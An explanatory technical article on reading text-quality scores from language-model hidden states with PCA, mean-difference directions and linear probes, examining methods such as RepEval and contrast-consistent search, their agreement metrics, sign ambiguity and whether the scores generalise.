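# Scoring text quality from a language model's hidden states with PCA and linear probes, and how far the scores generalise

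## Hidden states, linear scores and measures of agreement

A language model turns every text it processes into long lists of numbers, and several research groups have found that these numbers carry information about the text's quality. A simple way to extract it is to pick one list, multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. The total serves as a score for a quality such as the fluency of a summary or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. *RepEval* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several tasks that need such scores, including detecting harmful responses, selecting good training data for new models, and assembling pairs of better and worse answers from which a model can learn people's preferences. Human raters could do these tasks, but they are slow and must be paid.

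A score can match human ratings closely on one collection of texts but poorly on another. If the good texts in the first collection were also the long ones, a score that only tracks length would match the ratings closely there.

### From a text to a single vector

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 300-token essay produces 9,600 hidden states, or about 39 million numbers.

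A scoring rule needs one vector rather than all 9,600, so most researchers choose a layer and take the hidden state of the last token. They use the last token because these models process text from left to right. A token's hidden state can hold information about that token and the ones before it, but not later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Sheng and colleagues accordingly use the hidden state of one of the last few tokens.

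The alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, number by number. The average depends less on the last token, which may be a full stop. But it also includes the hidden states of early tokens, which the model computed from only the start of the text.

Researchers who use the last token usually wrap the text in a prompt, which gives them some control over what that token is. For fluency, Sheng and colleagues ask whether the text is fluent, insert the text, and end with the unfinished words "The sentence is". In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the model an essay question, a student's essay and then an instruction to evaluate the essay for a particular trait. The last token then falls where an answer would begin, and its hidden state reflects the question as well as the text, so the same summary has different vectors under different questions.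 When Sheng and colleagues plotted the same summaries' vectors under a fluency prompt and a coherence prompt, the two sets fell into clearly separate regions.

### From a vector to a score

A readout is any rule that turns hidden states into a score. Nearly all the readouts in this literature are linear, which means that they have the form

score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, with w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 1. A text with h = (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.8. Another with h = (0.5, 1, 2) scores 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7, so the readout ranks the first text higher.

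The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a text's hidden state lies. If the score is meant to track quality, w is a quality direction. The constant b shifts all scores equally and cannot change a ranking; Sheng and colleagues leave it out. Doubling w doesn't change the ranking either, but reversing its sign reverses the ranking. This matters for methods that find a direction without labels showing which texts are good.

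One such method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The other common approach is to fit w to human ratings. This produces a supervised probe, a small model trained to predict labels from the hidden states of a large model whose weights stay frozen.

With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred rated texts, some w will almost always reproduce every rating exactly, even if the ratings are random. Agreement on the texts used for fitting is therefore almost worthless as evidence, so w should be judged by its agreement with ratings of other texts.

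This research often compares linear readouts with two other automatic scorers that are easily confused with them. One is the prompted judge, a language model that is asked in words to assess an answer and writes its verdict as text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer, sometimes with a reference solution to consult. A linear readout instead computes a score from the model's hidden states. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, stress that a readout returns a real number, and the same one each time for the same input, whereas a prompted judge picks from a handful of grades and may pick a different one on a second run.

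A reward model is more similar to a probe. It scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one, as in the tests of *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic judges. Reward models usually end in a linear layer too, so the last step is the same w·h + b. But developers normally train the whole network on human preferences, which changes the hidden states h so that a linear layer can score them well. A probe uses the hidden states as they are. Its success is therefore evidence about what an ordinary language model already computes when it processes a text, while a reward model's success is mostly evidence that the training worked.

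### Measuring agreement

Studies report agreement with human raters in several currencies, and the figures do not convert into one another.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If raters rank four texts A, B, C, D and the readout ranks them A, C, B, D, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Only order matters, so the readout's scores can be on any scale.

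Pairwise accuracy is the share of text pairs in which the readout gives the higher score to the text that the raters preferred. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. The same four texts form six pairs, and the readout orders five of them correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.83.

F1 applies when the labels are yes or no, such as "good" or "not good". It combines precision (the share of texts marked good that are good) with recall (the share of good texts that the readout marks good) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a readout marks ten texts as good, eight of them correctly, and misses another eight good texts, it has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels. When half the texts are good, marking every text as good gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than this readout's score.

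Quadratic weighted kappa is the standard measure in essay scoring, where grades are whole numbers on a fixed scale. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) gives the general formula:

κ = 1 − (Σ W·O) / (Σ W·E)

The sums run over every pair of grades the two raters could give. O is how often a pair occurs, E is how often it would occur if the two raters' grades were unrelated, and W is the penalty for it. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the grades, so a two-grade gap carries four times the penalty of a one-grade gap. If a teacher grades four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the readout grades them 1, 2, 3 and 3, kappa is 0.875.

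Kappa, unlike Spearman correlation, falls when scores are on the wrong scale. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that it roughly equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of grades multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 whenever their averages or spreads differ. If the four essays are given 2, 3, 4 and 5, each one grade too high, the Spearman correlation is still 1, but kappa drops to 0.71. A projection onto a direction has no natural scale, so it must be mapped onto the grades before kappa is calculated. Chi and colleagues handle this by rescaling the human grades to run from 0 to 1 before fitting and clipping predictions to that range.

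*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes story-level from system-level correlation, and the choice between them can change the reported figure a good deal. Story-level correlation compares the stories written for each prompt and then averages over prompts. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores and then correlates the averages, so errors on individual stories largely cancel. A readout can therefore be good at telling which of ten systems writes best and still be poor at judging any one story. Story-level correlation is the more relevant measure for scoring single texts.

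### The rated texts

Five datasets supply most of the human judgements.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) contains 16 summarisation systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

Newsroom is a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries, but its human ratings cover only 60 articles, each summarised by seven systems. According to *Newsroom* (2018), three workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace rated each of the 420 summaries for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence.

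Chhun and colleagues built HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 short stories. For each of 96 prompts, it contains one story by a human and ten by story-generation systems. Three Mechanical Turk workers graded each story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

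ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, is a dataset from a public essay-scoring competition. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) describes it as containing nearly 13,000 essays that American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote in response to eight prompts. At least two trained raters graded each essay. An extension called ASAP++ adds grades for separate traits such as organisation and word choice.

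Raters in these datasets disagree often enough that we should not expect any readout to match them perfectly. Uto reports an average kappa of 0.754 between two human raters on ASAP. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two voters agreed in 81 to 82 per cent of cases when both had a preference, and in 63 to 67 per cent when ties counted as votes. A pairwise accuracy of 0.8 on MT-Bench is therefore about what one person achieves when predicting another's preference.

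### The argument

If a readout performs well on one of these datasets, we must accept four premises to conclude that it can judge texts nobody has rated.

1. A score that agrees with the labels can be read from hidden states.
2. The labels measure quality.
3. The direction follows quality and not a surface feature, such as length, formatting or authorship, that happens to accompany quality in the dataset.
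4. The same direction keeps its meaning on new texts.

Therefore the readout can judge new texts.

The measures of agreement are direct evidence only about the first premise. They compare scores with labels, so we can't tell from a high value what produced the agreement.

SummEval gives a reason not to take the second premise for granted. Its crowd workers and experts rated the same summaries under the same instructions, yet when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores, the correlation between the two groups was close to zero. Both sets of scores are labelled "coherence" or "relevance", but they cannot both be good measurements of those qualities. A probe fitted to the worse set could agree very well with its labels and still be useless for measuring quality.

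The third premise can fail even when the raters make no mistakes. In HANNA, the human stories averaged 3.76 across the six criteria, against 2.72 for those by GPT-2, one of the stronger systems. This gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but a direction that merely separates human from machine writing would also correlate with the ratings, without distinguishing a good human story from a bad one. Chhun and colleagues treated the human stories as outliers and removed them before computing their own correlations. Avoiding the problem requires a selection of texts in which authorship does not predict quality.

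As for the fourth premise, a direction might capture quality in school essays and still give misleading scores on fiction, because stating the point early and keeping to it helps an essay but may not help a story. Testing a readout on new essays from the same eight prompts would not reveal this, since they would resemble the old ones in every relevant respect. The test has to use other prompts, kinds of writing or criteria.

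A researcher can find a quality direction in a model's hidden states even if nothing the model later writes depends on it. Scores read from that direction could still be correct for new texts. To learn whether the model relies on the direction, one has to change the hidden state along it and see whether the model's output changes.

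## Finding a quality direction with PCA

To read a score from hidden states we need a direction, and PCA can find one from a handful of texts. For their scoring method, RepEval, Sheng and colleagues took five or twenty pairs of good and bad texts and ran PCA on the differences between their hidden states. On several datasets, the resulting scores agreed with human raters better than GPT-4's did. However, PCA finds whatever varies most in a set of vectors, which may not be quality.

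### What PCA computes

PCA starts from a set of vectors x₁, …, xₙ. It subtracts their average, x̄, from each of them, a step that statisticians call centring. For any direction u of length 1, the spread of the centred vectors along that direction is

variance along u = (1/n) Σ (u·(xᵢ − x̄))²

The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods for extracting useful features from data, equivalently defines the components as the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. A component's share of the variance is the variance along it divided by the total variance.

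PCA uses no labels, and centring removes whatever the vectors have in common. The variance along a direction u is also the same as the variance along −u. So PCA finds a line through the space but doesn't determine which end corresponds to better text.

In a mixed collection of texts, the first principal component of the hidden states would probably reflect topic or length, since those vary a lot between texts. The Alignment Forum post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* therefore recommends using PCA this way on samples that vary mainly in the concept of interest. The usual solution is to use pairs of texts. If two summaries of the same article differ mainly in fluency, subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what comes from the article.

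### The earlier method: reading vectors

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use PCA on the differences between paired hidden states to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness, morality and risk. For truthfulness, they give the model a question and an answer in a prompt that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and take the hidden state of the last token. They pair these hidden states, subtract within each pair, normalise the differences and run PCA on them. They score a new input by projecting its hidden state onto the first component, which they call a reading vector. Typically, 5 to 128 pairs are enough.

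The pairs can be random, so finding a direction this way needs no labels. Zou and colleagues use labels only to choose a layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

The method did well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, the readout picked the right answer 66 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. Asking the same model how truthful each answer was gave 59 per cent accuracy. The advantage was less clear with the 13-billion-parameter version, where the readout reached 50 to 54 per cent and asking the model gave 50 per cent.

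The results can also depend on which pairs go into PCA. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average because the sampled pairs differ in some superficial feature, which the first component captures instead of the intended concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports repeating 18 of their experiments, with 14 results within one percentage point of the original figure. But on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 62.7 per cent, down from 72.1 in the original.

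### How RepEval builds its direction

RepEval applies a similar method to text quality, but with pairs in which one text is known to be better. It uses Mistral-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

1. Choose good and bad texts. For fluency and consistency, Sheng and colleagues draw them from Asset, a set of simplified sentences that crowd workers rated from 1 to 100. For coherence they use GCDC, a collection of real-world texts with coherence grades from 1 to 3. They take texts from near the two ends of each scale, and each pair combines one good text and one bad text at random.
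2. Put each text into the prompt. The wording is the same for every criterion except for one phrase: "fluent", "coherent" or "consistent with Src", where Src is the source text, which the prompt then includes.
3. Run the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Call this vector rep.
4. Subtract within each pair. The difference may be good minus bad or bad minus good.
5. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first k components, d₁, …, dₖ.
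6. Add the components up with weights: d = Σ wᵢdᵢ.

To score a new text, one puts it into the same prompt, records its hidden state at the same layer and token, and computes

score = repᵀd

This is the dot product from the previous section, with d in place of w and no constant.

The number of components, k, varies. For fluency, Sheng and colleagues used k = 4 with both 20 pairs and 5 pairs. With five pairs, PCA hardly selects anything, because centring removes the average of the five differences and leaves at most four independent directions of variation. Four components therefore cover all the variation, and the weights and signs alone determine how they combine into a quality score.

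RepEval handles comparisons between two responses differently. The prompt contains both responses, A and B, along with a scoring rubric, and asks which is better. The direction d is meant to track whether the first response is the better one. Sheng and colleagues run the model twice, once with A first and once with B first, and choose A if

rep_ABᵀd > rep_BAᵀd

and B otherwise. Using both orders cancels any constant preference for the response in first place. Suppose that B is better by 0.3 but that whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. With A first, the score is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, which looks like a win for A. With B first it is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Since 0.2 is less than 0.8, the rule correctly picks B.

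The comparison prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, has slots for the two responses and the rubric but not for the user's question. Unless the responses included the question, the model compared them without it.

### When PCA finds something other than quality

An example with two numbers per hidden state shows how the method can fail. Let the first number measure quality and the second measure something irrelevant, such as formality. Suppose that four pairs of texts have these good-minus-bad differences:

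(3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1)

In every pair, the good text is 3 units higher on quality than the bad one. It is 1 unit higher on formality in half the pairs and 1 unit lower in the other half. On average, then, good texts differ from bad ones only in the first coordinate, quality.

PCA instead gives the formality axis as its first component. Centring subtracts the average difference, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The quality difference was the same in every pair, so centring removes it, and all the remaining variation is in formality.

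We can fix this by reversing the sign of half the differences, so that half are good minus bad and half are bad minus good. Flipping the last two gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). Their average is zero, so centring doesn't change them. The variance is now 9 along quality and 1 along formality, so the first component is the quality axis, which accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

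But flipping only helps if the difference in quality is large enough. If formality varies by 4 instead of 1, its variance rises to 16, and the first component is formality again.

| Differences | Variance along quality | Variance along formality | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 | 1 | formality, 100% |
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1), (−3, 1) | 9 | 1 | quality, 90% |
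| (3, 4), (3, −4), (−3, −4), (−3, 4) | 9 | 16 | formality, 64% |

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Write each good-minus-bad difference as μ + εᵢ, where μ is the average difference and εᵢ is what is peculiar to pair i. Let V(u) be the variance of the εᵢ along u. Without flipping, PCA maximises V(u), and μ plays no part. If half the signs are flipped at random, PCA maximises approximately

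(u·μ)² + V(u)

If the εᵢ are all perpendicular to μ, as in the example, the first component points along μ only when the squared length of μ is greater than the largest variance of the εᵢ along any direction. That is, the consistent difference between good and bad texts must be larger than the largest inconsistent one. When this condition fails, adding more pairs does not help, because PCA only estimates the wrong direction more precisely.

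Researchers flip the differences' signs in several ways. Zou and colleagues alternate them from pair to pair for some of their directions. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses exactly half of 4,000 pairs to build a direction that separates fast from slow reasoning. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) assigns each difference a random sign. That works well with many pairs but is risky with five, because there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five signs are the same, in which case centring removes μ completely.

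A neater option is Center PCA, as it is called in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing models' behaviour through their hidden states. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and runs PCA on all the vectors. Each pair's difference then appears once with each sign, at half its length, so the average is always exactly zero. In the first row of the table, this would recover the quality axis, which would account for 90 per cent of the variance, without anyone having to choose signs.

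Failing to flip caused a bug in repeng, a library for extracting directions from language models. The blog post *Two bugs in repeng* tests the library by comparing one fixed prompt about oceans with prompts about other things, then extracting a direction for oceans. If p is the hidden state for the fixed prompt and nᵢ are the hidden states for the others, the differences are p − nᵢ. Centring removes p along with the average of the nᵢ, so PCA only captures how the other prompts differ from one another. The library's direction had a cosine of 1.000, in absolute value, with the first component of those other prompts alone. The two directions were therefore the same up to sign, and the supposed ocean direction contained no information about oceans.

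Taking absolute values creates a different problem. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that scores computer-security papers for reproducibility by projecting their hidden states onto a PCA direction. According to its formula, PCA receives the absolute values of the differences, |v⁺ − v⁻|, which don't show which coordinates rise and which fall. Suppose reproducible papers differ from others by (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3) in three pairs. The absolute values are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the first component is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the true direction, (1, −1). A paper could then become much more reproducible without its score changing. Real hidden states won't be this extreme, but there is no reason to expect the formula to preserve the right direction.

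### Which end is good?

Even when PCA finds the right direction, it does not determine which end corresponds to better text. This is easy to settle for a single component if a few labelled examples are available. *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and reverses the component if the positive average is lower. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), which applies reading vectors to computer programs, sets the sign by checking whether correct programs tend to get high or low scores.

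The problem is harder for RepEval because it adds several components together. Reversing one of them changes the line itself, not just which end counts as good. In the third row of the table, the components are formality and quality. If, for illustration, the weights are their shares of the variance, d could be (0.36, 0.64) or (0.36, −0.64). A text that is one unit better and one unit more formal than another scores 1.00 higher with the first direction but 0.28 lower with the second. With four components there are 16 combinations of signs, which form eight different lines.

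Sheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing the signs. They ran PCA with the scikit-learn library, which sets each component's sign by a numerical convention unrelated to text quality. A wrong overall sign would have produced negative correlations with human ratings, so the sign must have been chosen in some other way. The most plausible way is by comparison with human scores, which would be another use of labels.

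### The mean difference

When we know which text in each pair is better, a simpler method is to average the good-minus-bad differences. In all three rows of the table, the average before flipping is (3, 0), which points exactly along quality. Increasing the variation in formality from 1 to 4 doesn't change this average, because the increases and decreases in formality cancel.

The mean-difference method doesn't need pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* defines the mean-difference direction as the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Researchers don't have to work out its sign or choose a number of components. Like the PCA method, it requires two groups, so a researcher with ratings from 1 to 5 must first decide which texts count as good and which as bad.

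Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove a sense in which the mean difference is optimal. Suppose we want a single vector v that turns the hidden state of each bad text into that of its good partner when we add it. If δ is the good-minus-bad difference for a pair and μ is its average, the expected squared error is

E‖δ − v‖² = E‖δ − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = μ, so the mean difference minimises the error. Finding the direction should be easiest when every difference is identical, but Im and Li also note that PCA without sign flipping then has no variation to measure, so its first component is undefined.

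Im and Li's experiments concern steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it writes to change its behaviour. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, including refusing requests and accepting correction, and measured how often it then chose the matching answer to multiple-choice questions. For all seven, the model chose the matching answer more often when steered with the mean difference than with the PCA direction. The rates were 90 and 64 per cent for refusal, and 90 and 68 per cent for accepting correction. When Im and Li projected the hidden states for accepting correction onto each direction, the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the mean difference but not along the PCA direction.

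These results probably exaggerate PCA's weakness. Im and Li define the PCA method on differences that all run from negative to positive, so centring removes their average. Zou and colleagues avoid this by alternating the signs. The optimality theorem is also about shifting hidden states, and the vector that shifts them most accurately may not rank texts best. If the texts vary a lot along some coordinates for reasons unrelated to quality, a readout can often rank them better by giving those coordinates less weight.

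*RepBench* (2026) makes a comparison that is closer to scoring and more favourable to PCA. It applies PCA to the hidden states themselves, then uses labels to choose one of the top ten components and its direction. PCA still did worse than both readouts that use labels directly, one of which was the mean difference. So choosing the best of ten components did not make up for computing the components without labels.

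The mean difference also has weaknesses. With few pairs, irrelevant features may not cancel. If formality goes up or down by 4 at random, its average is typically about 1.8 away from zero over five pairs and 0.9 over 20, compared with 3 for quality. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and the errors in all of them add up. More seriously, the mean difference includes anything that tends to accompany quality. If the good text is more formal in three pairs out of four, the differences in (quality, formality) are (3, 4), (3, 4), (3, 4) and (3, −4), and their average is (3, 2). Formality then contributes to the score, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not remove it.

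All this makes PCA an odd choice for RepEval. PCA is useful mainly because it doesn't need labels, but Sheng and colleagues had labels, because they chose one good text and one bad text for every pair. RepEval ignores these labels when computing the components and then has to find the sign another way. Sheng and colleagues could have computed the mean difference from the same five or twenty pairs, but they don't report a comparison with it, so we can't tell whether PCA improved RepEval's results over simple averaging.

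### How well RepEval did

Despite these problems, RepEval's scores agreed well with human judgements by the standards of 2024. Sheng and colleagues tested it on ten datasets of individually rated texts, including summaries, dialogue replies and sentences generated from structured data, and on four datasets of response pairs.

On single texts, the method's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.447 with human ratings of fluency in SummEval, compared with 0.245 for GPT-4. For coherence in Newsroom, the correlation was 0.444, well below the 0.623 of BARTScore, an older metric that scores a summary by the probability that a model called BART assigns to it, given the article. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Sheng and colleagues reported that the method beat every rival metric on half of the datasets with five pairs, and ranked first or second on seven datasets with 20 pairs.

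Both comparisons are slightly uneven. Sheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate fluency from one to five stars, which produces many ties, while RepEval's scores can separate any two summaries. GPT-4's coarser scale may explain part of its weaker result. BARTScore, in contrast, had an advantage over RepEval because it uses the article, while RepEval's coherence prompt contains only the summary.

The results on response pairs are easier to compare, because every method chose between the same two responses. The datasets are MT-Bench, introduced in the previous section; HHH Alignment, 221 pairs that test whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless responses; Auto-J, 1,392 pairs from a wide range of tasks; and Preference Bench, 2,000 pairs with 200 different criteria. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. Prometheus 2 is an open model trained specifically to judge texts.

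| Method | HHH | MT-Bench | Auto-J | Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepEval, 5 pairs | 95.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 87.2 |
| RepEval, 20 pairs | 97.7 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 67.4 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.6 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 89.9 |

RepEval with 20 pairs made five mistakes on the 221 HHH pairs, while GPT-4 made 20. On MT-Bench it matched GPT-4 and came close to the rate at which two human voters agree. On Auto-J it scored eight points below GPT-4 and five below Prometheus 2. On Preference Bench it beat GPT-4 but not Claude 3 Opus or Prometheus 2. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the best models available at the time, but much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these figures don't show how a readout would compare with a good prompted judge today.

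On every dataset, RepEval, which reads scores from a Mistral model's hidden states, was more accurate than the written verdicts of prompted Mistral-7B, by between 8 and 30 points. Sheng and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states can contain the right answer even when the model fails to write it. This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument, that a score agreeing with the labels can be read from hidden states. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because RepEval had labelled examples to work from and the prompted model had none. Sheng and colleagues also took the figures for prompted models from the Prometheus 2 paper, so differences in prompts may account for some of the gap.

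Sheng and colleagues built each pairwise direction from a different dataset than the ones they tested it on, using HHH pairs for MT-Bench, Auto-J and Preference Bench, and MT-Bench pairs for HHH. The single-text directions came from Asset and GCDC, and most of their tests were on other kinds of text. RepEval's accuracy therefore can't be due to fitting the direction to peculiarities of the test datasets, though the training and test sets might still share surface features that accompany quality.

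Sheng and colleagues also tested the method without a prompt, giving the model only the text to be scored for fluency and coherence. They found that the hidden states still contained information about both criteria. Including a prompt, however, makes it possible to target a particular criterion.

Sheng and colleagues also compared PCA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. They trained it to separate good texts from bad ones and used its estimated probability that a text was good as the score. The SVM needed 100 pairs to do about as well as PCA did with 20, which they take as a reason to prefer PCA. But the SVM had a non-linear kernel, which allows curved boundaries between good and bad texts, and this flexibility is often a disadvantage with few examples and thousands of coordinates. A linear method that uses the labels would have been a fairer comparison.

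In the last experiment, Sheng and colleagues replaced d with 2,000 random vectors, keeping the layer and token the same. The PCA direction scored higher than nearly all of them, on both single texts and pairs. They describe it as a "relatively optimal result", but this test can't show that it is close to the best direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Even the closest of 2,000 random vectors would usually have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the best direction. The experiment does rule out the possibility that any direction would have done as well, which could have happened if hidden states varied with quality along enough coordinates.

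### How many ratings does RepEval need?

Five pairs of texts are enough to compute d, and Sheng and colleagues present this small number as one of RepEval's main advantages. But one first has to choose which layer and token to take the hidden states from, and that choice also used human judgements.

They tried different layers with each of the last four tokens. They tested each combination on a validation set, measuring either correlation with human ratings or accuracy on response pairs, and used the best one for the test. They don't say which texts were in the validation set or how many. With 32 layers and four tokens, there are 128 combinations, before counting the choice of k.

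A handful of validation pairs would not be enough to choose reliably among 128 readouts. If every readout guessed at random, independently of the others, on 20 pairs, each would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right, but the chance that at least one of them did so would be 93 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their readouts are not independent. Even so, a researcher who saw a readout score 75 per cent on 20 pairs could not be confident that it was any good.

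The layers that Sheng and colleagues chose vary a good deal. For response pairs, the best layer was the 13th from the end with five training pairs and the second from the end with 20. For coherence, it was the last layer with five pairs and the ninth from the end with 20. Either many layers work about equally well and the choice matters little, or the best layer depends on which pairs are in the training set and a new user would have to repeat the search with their own ratings.

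The search doesn't make the test results misleading, provided that the validation texts were separate from the test texts. But a working scorer needs more than the five pairs used to find the direction, because the search also needs ratings. If the validation texts came from the same datasets as the test texts, RepEval had also been adjusted to those datasets before the test, so its success there would be weaker evidence of how it would do on a dataset with no ratings.

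## Reading a preference without labels

RepEval needs texts that people have labelled good or bad. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) find a direction without those labels. They show a model two texts, make it assert that the first is better and then that the second is better, and run PCA on the differences between the resulting hidden states. This works only if the model's judgement of the texts is what differs most between the two assertions. That usually seems to have been true on the datasets they used, but other researchers have found cases where it was not.

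### How the method works

Suppose we want to know which of two summaries is more coherent.

1. Put both summaries into a prompt as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask which is more coherent.
2. Add an answer that names one of the choices. Make one copy of the prompt that ends in "Choice 1" and another that ends in "Choice 2". The two copies form a contrast pair, which means that they differ only in the answer they assert.
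3. Run the model on both copies and record the hidden state of the last token, "1" or "2". Maiya and colleagues take it from the last layer. Call the two vectors φ⁺ and φ⁻.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of summaries. Then centre each set separately, by subtracting the average φ⁺ from every φ⁺ and the average φ⁻ from every φ⁻.
5. Compute φ⁺ − φ⁻ for each pair and run PCA on these differences. The first principal component is the readout's direction.

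To compare two new summaries, one projects their difference onto this direction and checks the sign of the result. The two texts stay in the same order in both runs, unlike in RepEval's comparisons, and only the last token changes.

The idea comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). Burns and colleagues wanted to get correct answers out of a model even when the text it writes is false. They answered each yes-no question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and looked for a direction in the hidden states along which the two answers get opposite values. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small probe to do this. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for prompting the same models. They also found that the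 first principal component of the differences between the two answers' hidden states often works, and Maiya and colleagues apply this version to preferences.

### Why centring removes the wording but not the judgement

Maiya and colleagues assume that a hidden state is roughly a sum of features, most of which are the same in both halves of a contrast pair:

φ⁺ = shared features + F⁺ + ε⁺

φ⁻ = shared features + F⁻ + ε⁻

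The shared features include everything that depends only on the two summaries, such as their topic and length. F⁺ and F⁻ are the features found in only one half, and ε⁺ and ε⁻ are whatever is left over. Subtracting one half from the other cancels the shared features and leaves the differences between the halves.

The two prompts should always differ in both wording and judgement. One ends in "1" and the other in "2", and one asserts something that fits the model's own assessment of the summaries while the other asserts the opposite.

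Let s be the wording contrast and j the judgement contrast. The difference φ⁺ − φ⁻ is s + j when the model's assessment favours Choice 1, and s − j when it favours Choice 2. If each happens in half the pairs, the average difference is s. Centring removes s and leaves +j for half the pairs and −j for the rest, so PCA finds j unless something else varies more.

Nobody has to flip signs here, because the better text is sometimes first and sometimes second. The balance matters, though. If Choice 1 is better in a share p of the pairs, the variance that remains along j is

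4p(1 − p)‖j‖²

This is ‖j‖² when p is 0.5, 36 per cent of ‖j‖² when p is 0.9, and zero when p is 1. A researcher without labels can't measure p, but can keep it close to 0.5 by shuffling the order of the two texts.

Single statements have no order to shuffle. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted PCA readouts to solutions of school maths problems and varied the share of correct ones. When all the solutions were correct, the readout became much worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, as the formula predicts. When all of them were wrong, it did at least about as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are. The size of j would then differ from pair to pair, and centring would not remove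 all of it.

### The sign

PCA does not determine the sign of a direction, so a positive score could mean Choice 1 or Choice 2. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which requires labels for the test set. They also sketched a way to determine the sign without labels, using conjunctions of statements. Maiya and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the sign, and they described the directions from their six main datasets as similar only "up to sign".

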